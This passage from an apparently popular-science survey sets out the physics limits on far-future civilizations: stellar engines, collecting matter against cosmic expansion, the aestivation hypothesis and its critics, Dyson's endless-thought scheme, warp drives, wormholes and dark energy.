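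Centauri Dreams' *moving a civilization the caplan thruster* (2026) describes a design of this kind by Matthew Caplan. Mirrors focus sunlight on the star's surface to drive off gas, and an engine collects the gas, fuses part of it and fires a jet. Caplan calculates that it could move the Sun 50 light-years in a million years, with about a thousand times the acceleration that a mirror alone would produce. At that acceleration, the Sun would reach 0.012$c$ in about 120 million years.

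Lingam and Loeb report that Alexander Svoronos's more ambitious Star Tug could reach a top speed of 0.27$c$ at perfect efficiency, or 0.1$c$ after about ten billion years at 20 percent efficiency. But reaching 0.27$c$ would use up so much of the Sun's mass that it would become a brown dwarf, too light to sustain hydrogen fusion and useless as a source of starlight.

Weak mirrors could still steer stars into close encounters with each other. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests using these encounters to build up the stars' speed until they could swing past the galaxy's central black hole and leave at about 1,000 kilometres a second. The paper proposes this as a way to move a galaxy by throwing stars out of it. If the stars were thrown towards the Local Group instead, they could overcome the expansion from at most about 50 million light-years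 away. Nobody has worked out how many stars a galaxy could launch this way, or how the Local Group would catch them.

Astronomers have looked for stars that engines might be moving. Lingam and Loeb argue that natural processes in the Milky Way are very unlikely to throw a star out at 0.1$c$, so a star moving that fast would suggest an engine. According to *The Search for Technosignatures*, their search of the Gaia space telescope's catalogue found no good candidates. *Gaia DR3 Limits on Stellar Engine Technosignatures in Nearby Stars* (2026) has since used 406,984 nearby stars to set upper limits on slower, steady acceleration. Neither search would detect the region Hooper describes, tens of megaparsecs across and with hardly any visible stars of less than twice the Sun's mass, if it lay around another galaxy.

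### Hauling matter or sending energy

A civilization that cares about mass and energy has no need to keep its stars shining on the way. Sandberg and colleagues estimated how much matter of any kind it could haul home by turning part of it into light and using the light as exhaust. Matter at distance $r$ recedes at $H_0r$. Cancelling that speed leaves a fraction

$$\frac{m_1}{m_0} = \sqrt{\frac{1-x}{1+x}}, \qquad x = \frac{H_0 r}{c},$$

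of the starting mass. Half of the matter would survive the trip from where $x$ is 0.6, and none from where $x$ is 1, about 14 billion light-years away. Adding up all the shells in between, they found that 35 percent of the matter would get home, or 12,427 times the mass of a typical supercluster.

That total applies only if somebody is already in place everywhere. If settlers first have to travel out at the speed of light, the matter is receding faster by the time they reach it. The limit shrinks to about 8 billion light-years and the total to 2,705 superclusters. Sandberg and colleagues give this as 7.7 percent of the reachable mass, but they are counting the mass in the original, larger sphere. About 42 percent of the matter inside the smaller sphere would reach home.

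These estimates leave out braking and the further acceleration of the expansion. Most of the mass is dark matter and thin gas. If builders cannot use these to power the move, the mass they could gather falls about a hundredfold. The usable mass of the home supercluster falls by a similar factor, so the ratio between the two need not change much.

The result depends most on the assumption that matter can be completely converted into light, which nobody knows how to do on any large scale. With fusion exhaust at 0.118$c$, the same formula gives about 120 superclusters instead of 2,705.

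Sandberg and colleagues also consider sending only energy. Settlers would convert matter into radiation where they found it, then beam half of the radiation home and half in the opposite direction to balance the momentum. A receiver such as a black hole would store the energy. A beam sent from 163 million light-years away would lose only about 1 percent of its energy to the expansion of space.

A typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light, by the paper's figures, so beaming home half of its mass-energy would deliver about 700 times as much energy as moving the star and collecting all its light. Beaming home half the output of fusion would still deliver about five times as much as moving the star. An infrared transmitter as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could keep the beam's spot smaller than the Sun at that range. Aiming the beam would be harder than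 focusing it, because the senders would have to predict where the receiver would be 163 million years later.

### Moving to the fuel instead

In *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, Loeb (2018) replied to Hooper that gravity has already gathered matter into clusters of galaxies. A bound cluster holds as much matter as about a thousand Milky Ways. Loeb thinks a civilization could move to a cluster instead of undertaking a matter-gathering project like the one Freeman Dyson suggested to him by e-mail in 2011. The centre of the nearest cluster, Virgo, is about 50 million light-years away, and the Coma cluster is six times farther.

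He also objects that nobody knows how to move a star, that small stars are too weak to travel far enough in time, and that Sun-like stars last only about ten billion years, though their lifespan is somewhat less of a problem if the engine turns them into red dwarfs on the way. His main objection, which is much harder to answer, is that a cluster offers hundreds of times the Local Group's resources, as much as a good fusion engine could gather, and getting there takes only a probe. At half the speed of light, the trip to Virgo would take about 100 million years. A civilization that still wanted to collect stars would do better to bring them to a cluster, where more stars are close by.

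### When there is time to wait

Over ten billion years, the Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules, equal to the kinetic energy it would have at 0.037$c$. A star therefore emits enough energy to move itself, and a builder short of power can usually compensate by applying it for longer. In Hooper's formula, half the power for twice as long gives the same speed.

Outside the Local Group, an engine that starts 11 billion years from now will cover only about half as much comoving distance as one that starts now and runs for the same time, and many of the stars will have burned out by then. However slowly the builders work, they will also have to use up mass to supply the momentum.

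Expansion won't carry stars out of reach within the Local Group, so there is no deadline for moving them. Even the tiny thrust from a perfect mirror could move a Sun-like star about 34,000 light-years in a billion years, a third of the way across the Milky Way, without using any of the star's mass as propellant.

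## Waiting for a colder universe and lasting without end

A civilization that has gathered its matter into one gravitationally bound group might do better to store its fuel than to use it at once. The universe is cooling, and the Landauer limit falls with temperature, so each joule could erase more bits later. If the civilization rationed its fuel well enough, it might even keep thinking forever. How well either plan could work depends on how cold the universe can get.

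### Why energy goes further in the cold

Sandberg and colleagues suggested in 2017 that old civilizations might already exist and be waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the sleep of some animals through hot summers. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would expand early, secure its raw materials and then do almost nothing for a very long time. It would be nearly invisible from outside, which would explain why nobody has seen aliens.

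The temperature of empty space is that of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the hot early universe. It is 2.7 kelvin today and halves each time space doubles in size. If dark energy has a constant density, however, there is a floor. Accelerating expansion surrounds every observer with a horizon, and no signal from beyond it will ever arrive. Quantum theory predicts that the horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at the temperature

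$$T = \frac{\hbar H}{2\pi k},$$

where $H$ is the expansion rate, $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. Nobody has detected such radiation. Ord's cosmological figures give a floor of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues give 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰, which corresponds to today's slightly faster expansion. On their figure, the most that a civilization could gain by waiting is

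$$\frac{2.7\ \text{K}}{2.67\times10^{-30}\ \text{K}} \approx 10^{30}.$$

A factor of 10³⁰ is about a hundred halvings of the temperature. At one every 12 billion years, the wait would last 1.2 trillion years, close to the 1.4 trillion that Sandberg and colleagues calculate. The mass-energy of the Earth alone would then allow more erasures than all the matter in the observable universe would allow now. Sandberg and colleagues also argue against starting early, because the number of erasures per joule grows exponentially during the wait. Energy used halfway through would allow only a tiny fraction of the erasures it could allow at the end.

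### Why nobody could collect the whole gain

A working computer gives off heat, which keeps it warmer than the sky around it. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization that fills a sphere with a radius $r$ of 163 million light-years, about the size of a supercluster. If it spends an energy $E$ evenly over a time $t$ and radiates like an ideal black surface, its temperature and its total number of erasures are

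$$T = \left(\frac{E}{4\pi\sigma r^2 t}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad N = \frac{E}{kT\ln 2} \propto t^{1/4}.$$

Getting ten times as many erasures from the same fuel therefore takes ten thousand times as long. The table shows three of their cases, with about 2 × 10⁶² joules of fuel. The last column and the longest duration are new calculations based on their figures.

| Working temperature | Power | How long the fuel lasts | Bits erased | Gain over working at 2.7 K |
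|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁵ W | About 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

(The paper prints 10⁸⁰ erasures for the warmest case, but its own power and temperature give 10⁹⁰.)

In the coldest case, the heat from a single erasure takes around 10¹⁷ years to leave the sphere. Sandberg and colleagues consider a temperature of 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. Below that, memory errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers they lack the energy to get over, so further cooling doesn't make memory more reliable. The sky will cool to 10⁻⁸ kelvin in about 270 billion years.

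The sphere would also be hard to hold together against cosmic expansion. By a rule that Sandberg and colleagues quote, gravity can bind a region of that radius only if it contains nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ solar masses, more than twice the mass they give for a supercluster. The builders would have to bring in the missing mass or build a smaller sphere, which would run hotter at the same power.

### The case against waiting

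The strongest criticism is that the waste entropy need not go into the sky. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, agree that erasing a bit must raise the entropy of something else by at least as much. But they point out that anything not yet in equilibrium can take up more entropy, and today's universe is full of such things.

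Take two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100, and suppose that each always needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal heat engine between them produces work, and the work drives a machine that erases bits and pushes their entropy into the colder block. No energy leaves the pair, so both blocks end up at 250 kelvin. Their entropy has risen by

$$1{,}000\,\ln\frac{250^2}{400\times100} \approx 446\ \text{joules per kelvin},$$

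which is room for 4.7 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The temperature of the sky appears nowhere in this calculation. The owner can erase these bits today or in a trillion years, and the number is the same.

The blocks still contain 500,000 joules of heat, which the owner can use by letting it flow to the sky through another engine. Bennett and colleagues consider an object with heat capacity $C$ (the energy that warms it by one kelvin) whose temperature in kelvin is $x$ times that of the sky. They show that its heat can pay for

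$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

erasures. For the two blocks together, this is 1.8 × 10²⁸ today and 2 × 10⁵⁸ once the sky has cooled to its floor. Here waiting helps enormously. An owner who starts now and keeps the blocks at the temperature of the sky as it cools gains almost nothing after the first 1.8 × 10²⁸, because no large temperature difference ever builds up again.

Erasing 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits between the blocks first lowers the final 2 × 10⁵⁸ by exactly that number, so the total stays the same. The waste comes from releasing heat to a warm sky, and a careful civilization could work for a very long time without doing that. It could even wall off some of the background radiation, let the sky outside cool, and use the temperature difference.

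Sandberg and colleagues are therefore right that a civilization could get far more from its last reserves of heat by waiting. Nearly all the erasures in the example still happen in the cold future, so Bennett and colleagues have not shown that the factor of 10³⁰ is available now. They conclude that nobody needs to be idle in the meantime. A civilization has a reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it.

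This greatly weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no other civilizations. Stars are releasing entropy into a sky that is still warm, so a civilization that cared about the far future would have a reason to stop them. Sandberg and colleagues expect such a civilization to leave the stars alone, because fusion uses up less than a thousandth of their mass. But preventing even small losses would be worthwhile if it took few resources. Bennett and colleagues also suggest, not very seriously, that dark matter might be ordinary matter that someone has stored.

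The largest black holes are colder than the sky, and Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could serve as heat sinks. One with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. A civilization that could send its waste heat into the hole would in principle get about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many erasures per joule without waiting for the universe to cool, though nobody has designed a way to do this.

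Both sides use simple models of an extreme environment. Bennett and colleagues note that even a tiny photon mass would change the result. If that mass were just below the experimental limit, ordinary radiation would stop carrying heat away efficiently at around 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin, and most of the 10³⁰ gain would be lost.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

Waiting for the universe to cool can at best increase an already large amount of computation. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thought. He assumed that a mind depends on the structure of its matter and not on the material. A mind that needed flesh and liquid water would have to stay warm and eventually run out of fuel.

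He then proposed that a copy of a creature, built to work at half the temperature, would think and feel the same things at half the speed. Nobody can yet test this scaling rule. The copy would use a quarter of the power, because it would have half as many thoughts a second and each would take half as much energy. A mind that kept cooling at the right rate could therefore have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy.

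This simple version fails because of waste heat. Dyson proved that the heat a given amount of matter can radiate falls at least as fast as the cube of its temperature, while the heat from thinking falls only as the square. Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could lose it. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, with only the matter in the Earth's biosphere as a radiator, that temperature is about 10⁻²¹ kelvin.

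Dyson's solution was sleep. The mind thinks for a while, then switches off while its radiator goes on shedding heat. Suppose that both its temperature and the share of time it spends awake fall as $t^{-p}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. The total amounts of thought and energy are then proportional to

$$\int t^{-2p}\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int t^{-3p}\,dt.$$

If $p$ is greater than one third but no more than one half, the total amount of thought grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite.

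Dyson chose $p = 3/8$ as an example. A mind that starts at 300 kelvin would cool to about 9 kelvin by the time the universe is 10,000 times its present age, and would then be awake 3 percent of the time. Each further ten-thousandfold increase in the universe's age would multiply the total time the mind had experienced by ten. Dyson estimated that keeping a society as complex as humanity going forever would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

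An endless life would also need somewhere to store its memories. Dyson thought immortality would hardly be worth having if one had to erase all trace of one's origins to make room. A digital memory can hold only a limited number of bits per atom, so he suggested storing information in quantities that vary smoothly, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars recede, more digits of the angle become meaningful, and the capacity grows with the logarithm of time. The stars must stay visible as they recede, but accelerating expansion eventually carries those outside a civilization's own group of galaxies out of view.

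### Why accelerating expansion defeats it

Dyson wrote before astronomers discovered that the expansion of space is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that a constant dark energy sets a minimum temperature, which makes his plan fail. Under Dyson's rule, the energy a thought uses is proportional to the thinker's temperature. Sleeping makes thoughts less frequent but doesn't reduce the energy each one uses. Once the temperature can fall no further, every thought uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store allows only a finite number of thoughts. The horizon's radiation cannot refill the store, because cooling a machine enough to use that radiation would take more energy than it supplied.

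At a floor of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the energy that the Sun emits in ten billion years would still power about 4 × 10⁶³ seconds of thought by a society as complex as humanity, if the society could wait long enough between thoughts to shed the heat. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

Krauss and Starkman went further and argued that endless thought would fail in any universe that expands for ever. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock to wake it. The clock uses energy while it runs, and any clock made from a finite amount of matter will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it.

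Spare copies reduce this problem but do not remove it. Sandberg and colleagues cite a proof that a system has some chance of lasting for ever if it keeps adding backups, and that the number of backups needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. Suppose each clock has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the working clocks then rebuild the broken ones. With 102 clocks, the chance that all of them fail in the same year within the next 10¹⁰⁰ years is about 1 percent. A finite store of matter could therefore last almost any finite time, but the yearly repairs would use some of the energy that sleep was meant to save.

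Krauss and Starkman's deepest objection is that a finite thinker cannot keep erasing information forever. Each erasure gives off heat and leaves the thinker in a lower energy state, and no finite object has infinitely many lower states. A reversible computer could avoid erasing, but with a finite memory it would eventually only rearrange the same data, which Krauss and Starkman do not count as life. Dyson replied that a mind using analog instead of digital computing could escape the argument, but nobody has built or fully specified such a mind.

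### A ceiling on all future computing

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, turned the temperature floor into a number. They imagine a civilization that sends out machines today at the speed of light in every direction. Wherever the machines find matter, including dark matter, they turn all of it into radiation and beam it home. Machines that travel more than half the distance to the horizon can never get a beam back, and the expansion of space weakens every beam that does arrive. The energy that reaches home is

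$$E_{\max} = \frac{\Omega_m c^5}{128\,GH} \approx 3.5\times10^{67}\ \text{joules},$$

where $\Omega_m$ is the share of the universe's energy that is in matter. Dividing this by the cost of erasing one bit at the horizon's temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would run into this limit in about 600 years.

The calculation assumes that space already expands at the constant exponential rate it will approach later. Correcting for this roughly doubles the energy. Krauss and Starkman also take the energy received to be 1/64 of what the horizon now encloses, but summing their own formula for the losses shell by shell gives about 1/22, which would triple the limit. Neither change makes much difference to a number with 120 zeros. The result depends far more on the assumption that machines can turn any matter completely into light. Without it,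 a civilization would collect only a small part of the energy.

The limit applies to the information that a single place can process irreversibly. Computing in distant galaxies and sending only the results home would not raise it, because each distant machine has limited time before it loses contact. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this method would process about a sixth as much in total as home could by itself. But galaxies that never report home can keep computing separately, so a civilization that did not need its results in one place could exceed the limit many times over. The critique by Bennett and colleagues does not change the limit, because Krauss and Starkman get the same figure by calculating how much entropy the collected energy could hold.

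### Stars, orbits and matter run down

A civilization planning for such times would also have to outlast everything it was built from. Most of the times below are Dyson's rough estimates:

| What happens | Time |
|---|---|
| The smallest stars burn out and cool | 10¹⁴ years |
| Passing stars pull planets like the Earth away from their suns | 10¹⁵ years |
| Most stars escape from their galaxies | 10¹⁹ years |
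| Protons decay, if they decay at all | At least 10³⁴ years |
| Solid rock flows like a liquid | 10⁶⁵ years |
| Black holes of the Sun's mass evaporate | 10⁶⁷ years |
| Black holes as heavy as a galaxy evaporate | Up to 10¹⁰⁰ years |
| All remaining matter turns into iron | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years |

Sandberg and colleagues used the same limit on proton decay in 2017. Dyson gave a lifetime of 10⁶⁴ years for a black hole of the Sun's mass, but his formula leaves out a numerical factor of about 16,000.

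The death of the stars would matter little to a civilization that had stored its fuel, because nearly all of their mass-energy would remain, although extracting it would require something better than fusion. Dyson estimates that chance encounters eject 90 to 99 percent of a galaxy's stars over about 10¹⁹ years, while the rest fall into the central black hole. A civilization could prevent this, because that period is millions of times longer than the wait for the sky to reach its lowest temperature, and gives even weak stellar engines enough time to correct the stars' orbits.

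Proton decay would be much harder to survive, because it would destroy the fuel, the computers and anything the builders might use to repair them. No one has observed a proton decaying. Dyson assumed that protons last for ever, but acknowledged this as the most serious uncertainty about the end of the universe.

If protons decay, the aestivation plan loses most of its benefit well before the fuel is gone. With a proton lifetime of 10³⁴ years, the fuel for the supercluster-sized civilization would release around 6 × 10²⁰ watts by decaying. If all of this became heat, it would keep the whole sphere at about 4 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin, even with every computer switched off. Waiting could then never bring a gain of much more than a factor of 600,000. This limit is an estimate from the paper's figures, and a larger radiator would raise it slightly.

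Even if protons are stable, quantum tunnelling lets atoms change places. After 10⁶⁵ years, no solid object would keep its shape, so a machine left dormant for that long would become a round blob and might not restart. A civilization could rebuild its machines before then, but this would take energy that Dyson did not include. Krauss and Starkman put the physical limit on a civilization's life somewhere beyond 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years.

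### If dark energy fades

The case against endless thought is much weaker if dark energy is not constant. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, showed that the horizon's temperature then falls along with the expansion rate. If $w$, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, stays fixed at any value even slightly above −1, the temperature eventually falls as $1/t$. The temperature of Dyson's sleepers needs to fall only a little faster than $1/t^{1/3}$, so the sky would always be colder than they were. His plan can also work if dark energy comes from a slowly changing field whose energy falls off faster than the inverse square of the field's value.

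Freese and Kinney also answer the objection that a finite thinker runs out of lower energy states. They argue that a growing horizon allows states of ever lower energy, but they call this speculative and are not sure that such a thinker would still count as finite. Even if they are right and the thinker could think for ever, no new matter could reach it while the expansion accelerated. Its memory would therefore stay limited, and it would have to keep forgetting things.

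If dark energy faded, the universe would have no lowest temperature, so each delay would make stored energy more valuable. A civilization that always waited for that gain would never use its energy. Sandberg and colleagues expect the wait to end anyway, either when the civilization's own heat keeps it warmer than the sky or when its matter begins to decay.

If dark energy faded only to a lower positive value, the temperature would still have a floor, though a lower one, and the amount of thought would again be finite. It would be worse if dark energy became negative and space collapsed, because the sky would grow hotter without limit. Dyson calculated that a mind in a collapsing universe would need infinite energy for a finite amount of thought, however fast it learned to think. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) concludes that life eventually ends in most models of dark energy.

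Present observations cannot tell us which of these futures will happen, and better ones may never settle the question completely. A measurement can show that $w$ is close to −1 but not that it equals −1 exactly, and Freese and Kinney argue that the temperature floor would disappear if $w$ stayed even slightly above −1. Endless thought would still require protons that never decay and machines that can always be repaired.

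## Ways round the speed of light and other proposed exceptions

Most of the verdicts so far depend on the speed of light, the expansion of space or the supply of energy, so an exception to any of these limits could overturn several verdicts. Physicists have looked for exceptions mainly in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter and energy bend space and time.

A crew can travel enormous distances within their lifetimes without exceeding the speed of light. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026), in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, cite a 1957 calculation by Edwin McMillan that a ship constantly accelerating at about Earth's gravity would travel 1.2 billion light-years in 21 years by its own clocks. More than 1.2 billion years would pass on Earth, and a beam of light would still arrive first. Time dilation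 shortens the trip for the crew but doesn't increase the number of galaxies they can reach.

### How a warp bubble would work

Just as expanding space carries distant galaxies apart faster than light, a bubble of distorted space might carry a ship. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, designed one that shrinks space ahead of the ship and stretches it behind. With the bubble moving at speed $v$ in the $x$ direction, the geometry is

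$$ds^2 = -c^2dt^2 + (dx - vf\,dt)^2 + dy^2 + dz^2.$$

Here $ds^2$ measures the separation between two nearby events. It is zero along a ray of light and negative along the path of anything slower. The function $f$ is 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside, where spacetime is flat. A ship at the centre moves with the bubble, so $dx = v\,dt$ and the bracket is zero. This leaves $ds^2 = -c^2dt^2$ however large $v$ is, so the ship never overtakes the light around it. Its clock agrees with clocks at home, and its passengers feel no acceleration.

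If the bubble speeds up steadily for half of a journey of length $D$ and slows down for the other half, the trip takes $2\sqrt{D/a}$, where $a$ is the acceleration seen from outside. Reaching Andromeda in a year would need an acceleration about ten million times that of Earth's gravity.

### The negative energy in the wall

Einstein's equations link geometry to matter, and physicists can work through them in either direction. Alcubierre chose a geometry and then calculated what matter would produce it. Almost any smooth geometry gets through this step, so his solution does not show that the matter can exist. The energy density comes out as

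$$-\frac{c^2v^2}{32\pi G}\,\frac{s^2}{r^2}\left(\frac{df}{dr}\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the distance from the ship and $s$ the distance from the line of travel. It is never positive, and all of it lies in the wall, where $f$ changes. For a bubble of radius $R$ with a wall of thickness $\Delta$, it adds up to a negative mass of about $v^2R^2/12G\Delta$. A bubble 100 metres in radius with a wall a metre thick, moving at the speed of light, would need about half the mass of the Sun. (Barzegar and colleagues warn that this sum is not the mass a distant observer would measure, which is zero.)

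Quantum theory allows some negative energy but limits how much can exist and for how long. Alcubierre pointed to the Casimir effect, in which the theory predicts a little negative energy between two closely spaced metal plates. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Lawrence Ford found that the quantum limits would force the bubble's wall to be nearly as thin as the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of gravity to fail. If the wall of the 100-metre bubble were a hundred Planck lengths thick, the formula would give a negative energy equivalent to about ten billion times the mass of the observable universe.

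Chris Van Den Broeck later brought the requirement back down to about the mass of the Sun. His bubble is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across when measured from outside but has room for passengers inside. Bobrick and Martire (2021), in *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, note that this design relies on Einstein's equations at scales where nobody has tested them.

### Steering from inside, and signals into the past

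Even with unlimited negative energy, the crew of a faster-than-light bubble could not control it. Light sent forwards from the ship moves at $c$ relative to the space around it, so relative to the bubble its speed is

$$c - v(1-f).$$

At the ship, $f$ is 1 and the light moves ahead at full speed. As it enters the wall, $f$ falls and the light slows, until it stops where $f = 1 - c/v$. If the bubble moves at twice the speed of light, the light stops where $f$ is one half. No signal from the ship can get any farther, so the crew cannot create, steer or switch off the front of the bubble.

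Someone outside the bubble would have to prepare the route beforehand, with equipment that travelled no faster than light. The first trip to a new galaxy would therefore take as long as it would without the bubble, and the region within reach would not grow, though later trips could be faster. A design called a Krasnikov tube works this way, as a fixed corridor that shortens round trips, but Bobrick and Martire report that it needs far more energy than Alcubierre's bubble.

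Faster-than-light travel also makes it possible to send messages into the past. Suppose Earth sends a bubble at ten times the speed of light, and it meets a ship 10 light-years away that is receding at half the speed of light. The trip takes one year by Earth's clocks, but by the ship's clocks the bubble arrives 4.6 years before it leaves. If the crew reply with a bubble that moves at ten times the speed of light relative to the ship, the reply reaches Earth 3.2 years before Earth sends the first bubble.

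Alcubierre's single bubble contains no such loop, but he thought it would probably not be hard to create one with a similar design. Physicists can rule out the loops if they give up the principle that the laws of physics are the same for every observer moving at a constant velocity. That principle has passed many tests, while nobody has seen anything travel faster than light.

A bubble might not last long. Finazzi and colleagues calculated in 2009 that radiation would build up at the front of a faster-than-light bubble, its energy growing exponentially until it probably destroyed the bubble. In a later simulation by Clough and colleagues, even a slower-than-light bubble was unstable.

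### Designs that use ordinary matter

Around 2021, several physicists claimed to have designed warp drives without negative energy. Santiago, Schuster and Visser showed in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* (2021) that three of these claims failed. The energy density at a point depends on how the observer is moving, so the energy density in the wall of a warp bubble can be positive for some observers and negative for others. Within the framework used in the three papers, every physically reasonable warp drive has negative energy density for some observer.

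Under further plausible assumptions, such drives also violate the null energy condition, a weaker requirement that everyday matter easily meets. For a simple material, the condition is that energy density plus pressure must not be negative in any direction. A stretched cable has negative pressure, but it would violate the condition only if its tension exceeded its mass-energy per unit volume. The best steel snaps at a tension hundreds of billions of times smaller.

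Bobrick and Martire argue that every warp drive is a shell of material coasting at a constant velocity, so it needs an engine to start moving. The shells they describe that use ordinary matter always travel slower than light.

Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, worked out a detailed example, a shell of matter with an inner radius of 10 metres, an outer radius of 20 metres and 2.4 times the mass of Jupiter. It is more than 600,000 times as dense as an atomic nucleus. Scaled up until it was as dense as water, it would be wider than the orbit of Mars and have the mass of 28 million Suns. Unlike in a plain shell, light takes 7.6 nanoseconds longer to cross it in one direction than in the other. In their simulations, the matter met all the usual energy conditions.

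Fuchs and colleagues did not solve the problem of accelerating the shell. Getting it to 2 percent of light speed would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in nearly seven million years. Armstrong and Sandberg's launcher could send a 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light with far less energy, so the shell would be useless for settling galaxies even if everything in the paper is right.

Barzegar and colleagues say that Fuchs and colleagues are wrong, because the shell does not solve Einstein's equations. They calculate that the pressure at its inner edge would have to be negative, whereas Fuchs and colleagues assumed it was positive. This objection may not rule out the design. The calculation assumes that clocks inside the shell run at the same rate as clocks far away, but Bobrick and Martire find that a shell of ordinary matter must slow the clocks inside it. The calculation also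 applies to a starting guess, with equal pressure in all directions, that Fuchs and colleagues later replaced. Barzegar and colleagues' stronger objection is that a bubble whose geometry never changes is at rest for a distant observer moving alongside it, so the design does not explain how a warp drive would take anyone anywhere.

Faster warp drive designs still require negative energy. Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, tested four designs at speeds from 0.1 to 2.5 times that of light. At the standard settings, the walls of all four violated the null energy condition. For Rodal's design, from *A warp drive with predominantly positive invariant energy density* (2025), checking only the usual set of observers missed about 73 percent of the sampled places where some observer would measure negative energy. José Natário's design, also among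 the four, moves without any overall stretching or shrinking of space. *Zero expansion is not free* (2026) is about the smallest amount of negative energy that drives of this kind can have.

No proof covers every possible design for faster-than-light travel. Ken Olum proved in 1998 that such travel requires negative energy, but Le notes a later argument that Olum's assumptions fail for many warp drives, including Alcubierre's. A recent proposal by Huey uses thin, endless membranes of positive energy, so the theorem of Santiago and colleagues does not apply to it. Nobody could build an endless membrane, but the proposal shows that the theorems hold only when their conditions are met.

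### Wormholes

A wormhole would be a short tunnel between two distant places. In 1988 Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out what a wormhole would need for a person to travel through it. Light rays that converge as they enter the tunnel have to spread apart as they leave, but the gravity of ordinary matter only pulls rays together. Holding the tunnel open therefore requires material that violates the null energy condition. At the narrowest point, where the radius is $r$, the material's tension must be $c^4/8\pi Gr^2$. For a radius of 10 metres, this is 5 × 10⁴⁰ pascals.

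Building a wormhole would not extend a civilization's reach either. Suppose the builders keep one mouth on Earth and send the other to Andromeda at 99 percent of the speed of light. The trip takes 2.5 million years by Earth's clocks but only 356,000 by a clock on the travelling mouth. If clocks at the two mouths stay synchronized through the tunnel, people on Earth can walk through to Andromeda after 356,000 years. They come out at the place and time that the mouth reached by ordinary flight, which is still inside the future light cone of its launch.

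Such a tunnel could allow contact with settlers in galaxies from which no signal can ever reach home, because they could walk back through it. It would also work as a time machine. If the builders brought the travelling mouth straight back from Andromeda, anyone who stepped into it on Earth would come out of the other mouth 4.3 million years earlier.

Only a wormhole that already existed could lead somewhere beyond the present limits, and nobody has found one. Barzegar and colleagues point out that a wormhole, unlike a warp drive, could always have existed.

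### Why entanglement carries no message

Two entangled particles give linked results however far apart they are, which looks like instant communication. Take a pair of photons whose polarizations always match, and let two people test them with filters set at angles $a$ and $b$. The second photon gets through along with the first with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2(a-b)$, and gets through when the first is blocked with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2(a-b)$. Its total chance of getting through is

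$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2(a-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2(a-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The result does not depend on the angle $a$, so the receiver sees a random half of the photons arrive however the sender turns the first filter. The link shows up only when the two compare their records, which cannot travel faster than light.

Quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown state exactly. If it did, the receiver could make thousands of copies of each photon and measure them all to learn the angle the sender had chosen. A superintelligence could get around this limit only if quantum mechanics is wrong, because a cleverer arrangement of filters wouldn't help.

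### Changing dark energy

A civilization might try to remove the dark energy that drives galaxies apart. Sandberg and colleagues doubt that this is possible, since nobody knows how to affect dark energy. Any change would also have to start in one place and would probably spread no faster than light. It could never affect a galaxy that light can no longer reach, though it might keep the galaxies it did reach in contact with one another.

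They also warn that even a small change could be as destructive as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards as a bubble. The damage would depend on where the energy went. On Ord's cosmological figures, each cubic metre of space contains 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules of dark energy. If all of it turned into radiation in place, empty space would warm to only 29 kelvin. Computing would then take about ten times as much energy, but planets would hardly be disturbed. If the energy instead collected in the bubble's wall, then 1,000 light-years from the start the wall would instantly deliver 1.7 billion joules to each square metre, as much as two weeks of full sunlight. The wall would get stronger as it spread, and if it moved at nearly the speed of light, it would give almost no warning.

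### Making a new universe

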